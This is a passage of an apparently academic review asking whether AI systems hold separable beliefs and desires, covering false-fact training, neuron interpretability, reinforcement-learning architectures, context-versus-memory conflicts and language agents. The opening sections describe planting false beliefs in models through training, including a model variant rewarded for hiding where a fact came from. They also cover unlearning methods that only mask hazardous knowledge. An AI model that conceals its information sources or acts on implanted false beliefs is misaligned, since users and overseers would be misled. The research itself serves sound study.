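Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that training models on documents about a single false fact had a side effect: the models lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. To measure this, they asked models whether things were real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for 24 real things with the average for 24 fictional ones. Some of the fictional things were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as the Ondari River.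 The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

Training a model to believe one made-up claim therefore seems to have made it more willing to believe others. This is evidence against complete modularity in these models, but not necessarily against the possibility of a cleaner edit, since the training method might be too imprecise.

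Sutradhar and Roger also tried to create beliefs that last for only one conversation. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a tag containing the fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model ordinary questions. In one example, the tag described New York City as the capital of Canada and placed it in the Himalayas, and a user asked for help with a travel guide to Canada's capital. On simple questions, the model treated the new fact as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of answers before this training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

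This method preserved most of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. With a low learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights less, the false facts had no effect without the tag. At higher rates, the model treated them as true even without it. After careful training, adding or removing the tag can therefore switch a fact on or off without changing the weights again.

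It is less clear that the model believes the fact in the tag. When challenged, the model abandoned that fact more often than models trained on it alone, which suggests it may only have been supposing the fact was true. Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a middle layer's activations make the model more likely to produce. In the original model, a false fact in the tag brought up words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, a false fact brought up these words no more than a true fact did.

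That is some evidence that the model wasn't privately rejecting the fact, but a model that suspends its doubts for the length of a story might show the same thing. They also trained a version that was rewarded for using the fact without mentioning the tag. They acknowledge that this could have taught the model to hide where the fact came from without making it believe the fact more strongly.

### Does a neuron with one job store a belief?

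Researchers have recently challenged another part of the case against discrete beliefs, the idea that hidden units have no clear meaning. In language models, the hidden units of the multi-layer perceptrons are called neurons. Many researchers thought that networks saved space by using the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, an arrangement called superposition. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

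*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that this evidence had been misread and that most neurons are now understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives the main estimate as about 90 per cent of neurons having one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

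Work by other groups is consistent with this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons could describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features that sparse autoencoders extract. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from an Anthropic research programme that examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

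However, a model may still need many neurons at a time. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model that were active for each token, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number per token grew about twentyfold. This makes it less likely that a handful of neurons will explain any given answer in a large model, though it is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job.

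If the findings about neurons hold up, many language models fall outside the class of networks that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind, because these models' hidden units have clear meanings. Their beliefs may still not be discrete, because a neuron usually represents a concept, whereas the content of a belief is a whole proposition.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off could weaken both of these unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact.

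A version of Network A with perfectly clear neurons would have the same difficulty. Suppose it had one neuron for "cat", one for "dog" and one for "fur". Removing the "fur" neuron would affect "dogs have fur" as well as "cats have fur", and removing the "cat" neuron would affect everything the network had learned about cats. To remove only "cats have fur", an experimenter would have to change whatever links "cat" to "fur" without changing what links "dog" to "fur". Clear neurons should make such links easier to find, but they don't guarantee that each link can be changed separately.

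A network may still hold a fact that it seems to have lost. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, Henry could fail to say where the keys are because he has lost the belief or because he can't bring it to mind. Before concluding that a belief has been removed from a network, an experimenter should therefore try to recover it, for instance with different prompts or a little further training.

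## Which architectures break the rule of one role per attitude?

A network's design partly determines whether it can keep beliefs and goals separate. Some designs have a variable for each, while others store only numbers that already combine the two. A design's equations therefore suggest how the uniqueness assumption might fail: two attitudes could share one relation, one attitude could be spread over several relations, or no state could have the role. The equations are a less reliable guide to large networks, which can learn structure that the equations don't specify.

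### One number for both

Model-free reinforcement learning stores the results of past experience without learning how the world works. Its best-known form, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This number estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the change

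Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the agent learns. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the stored one.

With Q-learning, the two agents that chose alike at fixed odds would also look the same internally. If the key is on the left 80% of the time and is worth 1 there, the learned value of going left is about 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the key is there only half the time but is worth 1.6, the value is about 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

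Nothing in the table seems to have the role of a belief about what an action will lead to, since no change to a value would count as a change of expectation rather than a change of taste. This seems more accurate than saying that belief and desire share a state, because a shared state would have a definite content, such as "the key is on the left", that played both roles, and the number 0.8 has no such content.

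This conclusion applies only to beliefs about consequences. A Q-learner still has to recognise which state it is in, so a network that learns Q-values from pictures could have a belief-like state about where the key is now. The conclusion is also less certain for a large network than for a table of values, because the Sokoban network learned by a model-free method and still formed plans several moves ahead.

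### A map times a list of rewards

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, splits each value into two parts. Let r list the reward in each state, and let T contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent behaves as usual. The values of all the states are then

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r,

where I is the matrix that leaves r unchanged. As *Reward Bases* points out, an agent that has stored M can recompute every value as soon as r changes. Each entry M(s, s′) is the time the agent can expect to spend in s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted, according to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. M is therefore a map of what will happen, and r records how good each outcome is.

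*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes an experiment that distinguishes the two kinds of learner. Room 1 leads to room 3, then to room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4, then to room 6, which contains $1. With γ = 1, both learners give room 1 a value of 10 and room 2 a value of 1, so both prefer to start in room 1.

The experimenter then swaps the two prizes and lets the learners discover this by starting them in rooms 3 and 4. The Q-learner lowers its value for moving from room 3 to room 5. If α is 0.5, the first visit changes it from 10 to 10 + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = 5.5. But the Q-learner hasn't been back to room 1, so its value for starting there is still 10, and it makes the wrong choice. In the other learner's map, the row for room 1 has a 1 for each of rooms 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the rest. Once that learner has recorded the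 new prizes, multiplying this row by r gives 1 for room 1, and the same calculation gives 10 for room 2, so it switches immediately.

The map also has a weakness. Suppose the prizes stay in place, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The table shows the values each learner assigns to rooms 1 and 2 after exploring only from rooms 3 and 4.

| What changed | True values | Q-learning | Successor representation | Full model of the rooms |
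|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| The prizes | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |
| The routes | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 |

A full model stores each connection separately and computes where room 1 leads on demand. The successor representation stores only the final result, so its row for room 1 doesn't change until the agent starts from room 1 again.

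The map also reflects the agent's old goals. Suppose room 3 has a side door to room 7, which contains $5. The agent has always ignored it in favour of the $10, so its map gives room 7 a 0. If the prize in room 7 rises to $20, the agent will still value room 1 at 10, although it could now get 20. As *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes, a new reward usually calls for new behaviour, which the map can't supply because it describes the old behaviour. An experimenter can change r without changing M, so the two are separable. But M is a belief about where the agent will end up if it keeps acting on its previous desires, and it may stop being true when those desires change.

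People seem to be somewhere between the last two columns of the table. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), participants adapted to both new prizes and new routes, but did significantly better with new prizes. They also did badly when a change in prizes alone changed the best action at a later choice, as in the case of room 7. Slower learning about routes might explain the first result, but a full model with a slow learning rate for routes wouldn't predict the second. This is fairly good evidence that people store predictions partly apart from rewards, in a form that depends on their habits.

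### How far does reward shape a world model?

Other agents learn an explicit model of the world, predict rewards with it, and use the predictions to choose actions or to train a policy. These agents seem to keep belief and desire in separate components, but whether they do depends on what the model had to learn.

MuZero, an agent from DeepMind that plays Go, chess and Atari games, has three learned functions. In the notation of He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, slightly simplified, they are

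z₀ = h(s), (zₖ₊₁, uₖ) = g(zₖ, aₖ) and (πₖ, vₖ) = f(zₖ).

MuZero uses three functions to search through possible sequences of actions before it moves. The function h turns the current state of the game into a list of numbers, z₀. The function g takes a list and an action, and predicts the next list and the reward, u. The function f takes each list and predicts which actions the agent will favour, π, and the total future reward, v.

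Training penalises errors in the predicted rewards, favoured actions and values, but it does not require zₖ₊₁ to match the next state of the game. Suppose one door leads to a kitchen and another to a garden, and both are worth 5 to the agent. A model that confused the two would not be penalised in training as long as the same actions were best in each. It would have no way to respond if the agent later needed something from the kitchen.

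Researchers call a model value equivalent if it gives the right values for a chosen set of policies and value functions, even if it is wrong about everything else. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that MuZero's training can be understood in terms of value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models are value equivalent, until only the true one is left. This result bears directly on belief because it means that an agent with one goal can use a model that leaves out everything irrelevant to that goal, while an agent that must serve every possible goal needs an accurate model of the world.

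He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model works. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks (balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. When an agent behaved as usual, its model predicted rewards accurately a step or two ahead. Errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take.

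The researchers then removed the learned policy that normally guides the search and let the agent plan freely with its model. This worked to some extent on the pole task but failed completely on the other two, although a search using the true rules worked. MuZero's model seems useful mainly for refining what the agent already tends to do. Like the successor representation, it is tied to past behaviour.

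These results don't show that reward caused the problem, because a model that predicted everything about the game could also fail on sequences it had rarely seen. He et al. suspect that training a model to predict observations would help it generalise from limited data, but they didn't test this. They changed only the agent's behaviour, not its rewards.

Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, does learn to predict observations. Its model has to represent the kitchen and the garden differently if they look different, regardless of their value to the agent. He et al. describe predicting observations as wasteful, since the model also has to learn details that don't matter for the task. Those details are an advantage for a separate belief state, though, because a new goal might depend on them.

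Dreamer wouldn't adapt to a new goal immediately, because it acts on a policy trained on imaginary experience that its model generates. If an engineer replaced the reward predictor, the agent would behave as before until it had trained a new policy. MuZero plans as it acts, so new rewards could affect its search, but the search also relies on policy and value predictions (π and v) learned from the old rewards. Dreamer comes closest to having a belief in one part and a desire in another, but its behaviour depends on a third part, the policy, which already combines the two.

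### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference seems at first to leave no role for desire. Researchers have also used this theory of the brain, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, to design artificial agents. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. If a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it, which is perception, or move the body to make it come true, which is action. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts that the arm is up, and the muscles raise it to match the prediction.

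Andy Clark welcomes the consequence in *Beyond desire?* (2020), arguing that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". If he is right about the arm, the same prediction is both a forecast and a target, which would be a clear case of two attitudes sharing one relation.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) objects that theories that explain both beliefs and desires as predictions leave out a distinction needed to explain behaviour. Belief-like states track what is probable, while desire-like states track what is valuable. Single-construct theories instead distinguish the two by precision, the weight the brain gives a prediction relative to sensory evidence. A low-precision prediction is revised to fit the evidence, as a belief should be, while a high-precision prediction resists revision and drives action.

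*Active inference and speech motor control* explains that this lets a prediction be a belief or a desire, but not both at once. To move an arm, the brain would have to ignore the arm's actual position, yet people notice and correct errors mid-movement. People can also expect one outcome and want another. This seems a strong objection to using a single prediction as both belief and desire.

Active inference agents that make decisions have a different structure, however. They choose the plan π with the lowest expected free energy,

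G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − (expected information gain).

E averages over the outcomes o that the agent expects if it follows the plan, and p(o | C) assigns high probabilities to outcomes the agent prefers. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) gives the examples of warmth when cold and water when thirsty. The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. *A World unto Itself* (2019) calls the two parts pragmatic and epistemic value.

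Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the key is on the left, and its preferences give "I find the key" a probability of 0.9 and "I find nothing" 0.1. The average of ln p(o | C) is

0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.54

for going left, and −1.86 for going right. Looking in either room would reveal where the key is, so the information gain is equal, and the agent goes left. If an engineer reverses the preferences, the two scores change places and the agent goes right. It still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the key is on the left.

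Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer replied in 2022 to the charge that active inference eliminates desire. They accept that an active inference model of motor control needn't contain desires, but argue that a model of decisions does contain them, because its preferences specify both what the agent wants and how much. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly holds that the theory keeps desire because it includes preferences, and notes that minimising expected free energy includes maximising expected utility as a special case. In the formula for expected free energy, ln p(o | C) serves as the utility.

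The reply seems right about the decision models. Calling a preference a "prior expectation" gives it the same format as a belief, but the uniqueness assumption allows attitudes to share a format. The preference and the belief still have separate roles, because p(o | C) doesn't change when the agent sees evidence about the key, and the agent's estimate of the key's location doesn't change with p(o | C). The agent's expectations about its own future do depend on its preferences, since it expects to choose plans that lead to what it prefers, much as people who decide to go to the shop expect to be there soon.

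### Weights against context

A transformer's weights can store the fact that Paris is in France while its prompt contains the sentence "Paris is in England". If information from the two sources affected behaviour according to different rules, belief would be spread over two relations.

Whether a model answers from its prompt or from its own knowledge depends partly on how it is prompted. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When the model had already given its own answer and then read that a new source disagreed, the figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed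 the false sentence between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

After committing to an answer, all five models resisted the false sentence more if the fact was about something popular, which they had probably encountered often in training. This would be expected if they weighed new evidence against an existing belief. But when they saw only the false sentence and the question, popularity made little difference for four of the five. A person weighing evidence would be more reluctant to accept a false claim about a famous film than about an obscure one in both situations. The models may instead have treated the sentence as the premise of an exercise, in which case following it was closer to supposing than to believing.

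Instructions don't fully separate a model's own knowledge from the passage it is given. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models with passages that agreed or disagreed with what they already believed. When GPT-5.2 had to rely on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2 per cent with a passage that agreed, 71.8 per cent with an implausible passage that disagreed, and 33.7 per cent with a plausible passage that disagreed. Its knowledge also interfered when it had to rely on the passage alone, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower for implausible passages than for ones that matched its beliefs.

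Superficial details of a prompt can affect a model's answer as much as evidence does. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with false statements about the capitals of 218 countries and found that larger models tended to rely more on memory. But rephrasing the question could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by 80 percentage points or more. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, adding 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent. Irrelevant text had the opposite effect in some other models. The balance between memory and context therefore doesn't seem to be stable or rational.

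Experiments on activations help clarify how the two sources are related. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1 8B to follow instructions either to ignore the context or to use only the context. By swapping activations between prompts, they found that the model encodes the instruction in layers 12 to 16 and retrieves an answer in later layers. The memorised answer and the answer from the context enter at partly different layers, which suggests different mechanisms.

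A single direction in layer 16 controls which answer the model gives. If u is that direction, with length 1, the intervention is

h_new = h − (u · h)u + c u,

where c = 6 makes the model follow the context and c = −6 makes it follow its memory. Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and used only this intervention. The model answered 83 per cent of the test cases correctly under both settings, compared with 95 per cent when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked 73 per cent of the time in a version of the model without the special training, so the training probably didn't create it. The researchers also found such a direction in a Gemma and a Mistral model.

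This resembles the routers that select between a character's belief and reality. It raises the same doubt, because a model that outputs "England" may only be reporting the content of the text.

The mechanisms for retrieving the answers aren't cleanly separate either. Some researchers had proposed that certain attention heads promote memorised answers and others promote answers from the context. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) identified the four heads in a Gemma model whose removal most favoured the context's answer when one sentence contradicted the model's memory. When a whole paragraph supported the false claim, removing two of these heads had the opposite effect. A head's contribution therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, which counts against the idea that each source has its own set of parts.

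If facts stored in a model's weights and information in its prompt fed into one belief role, the model might mark both as true in the same way. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in more capable models, truth probes trained on stored facts also worked for answers based on a passage in the prompt. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) subtracted the activations for a false response to each statement from those for a true one, with and without relevant context, and compared the two resulting directions. These were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and much closer in the middle ones, but never identical. The angle between them was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned.

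The convergence is weaker evidence than the probes, because both directions come from comparing an instruction to support a statement with an instruction to refute it. Some of the similarity could come from those instructions rather than from truth.

As with fragmented human beliefs, storing information in different places wouldn't by itself give it different roles. How models use the information matters more. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models used a false fact in practical tasks whether they had learned it in training or read it in a prompt, but they gave up the prompted fact more easily. Together with the truth probes, this fits two stores that serve largely the same role better than two separate belief roles. The main exception is a prompt that the model treats as a supposition, which may have its own role.

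### Beliefs in a text file

It is easy to see how language agents store beliefs and goals. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps records in files between calls. The best-known examples are the simulated residents of a town called Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent has a file called a memory stream, which contains sentences about its observations, relationships, aims and plans. The program scores each sentence for importance, recency and relevance to the situation, and puts the highest-scoring ones in the model's prompt. The model then plans the agent's actions.

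The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that these agents have beliefs and desires on most theories of what those are. The best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream that means P, and the best candidate for its desire that P is the sentence "You desire that P". One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, then invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, and that their language of thought is English.

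An engineer can edit one sentence without editing another. Changing "the key is in the left room" to "the key is in the right room" leaves "You desire to reach the key" unchanged. The sentences are also discrete, unlike facts in a network's weights.

It is less clear that the two sentences stand in different relations to the agent. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) claims that a stored sentence counts as a belief or a desire because of how the program uses it. But in Smallville, beliefs and desires are in the same file and go through the same scoring before they reach the model. The program doesn't need to treat "You desire that P" differently from any other sentence. Only its wording marks it as a desire, and taken literally, it states a fact about the agent. A person can believe that they want to exercise more without having much desire to. If being in the memory stream is the only relation,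 beliefs and desires share it, and any real difference between them arises when the language model processes the words.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* also describes a modified agent with one module for beliefs and another for desires and plans. Each handles its contents differently and sends them to a central workspace. The two modules are close to a literal belief box and desire box, because moving a sentence from one to the other would change its role without changing its wording.

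Even then, the language model would do all the reasoning, and it has information and tendencies of its own. *One STEP at a time* (2024) describes a common classification of language agents' memory that counts the model's weights as procedural memory, like a person's knowledge of how to ride a bicycle. But weights also contain facts. The memory stream may record that the agent wants a party, while the knowledge that parties need guests and that Valentine's Day is in February comes from the weights. If a sentence in the file contradicts the weights, the experiments on conflict suggest that the outcome could depend on the wording of the program's prompt.

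Goals can come from the weights too. The grid-world agent that kept collecting a useless key was never instructed to collect it. If an engineer deleted the sentence about the party and the agent still planned one, the sentence wouldn't have caused the plan. A more informative test would swap the belief files of two agents with different goals, then swap their goal files, and check whether each agent's plans changed to match the new contents. The test should include facts that contradict the model's training, because an agent that acts correctly on "the shop sells milk" might be relying on its training instead of the file.

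Success would show that the whole agent, including its files, has separable beliefs and goals, but not that the network does. The lookup network from the key example could receive its goal from one file and the key's location from another. An engineer could then edit either file without touching the other, but the network itself would still have no variable for where the key is.
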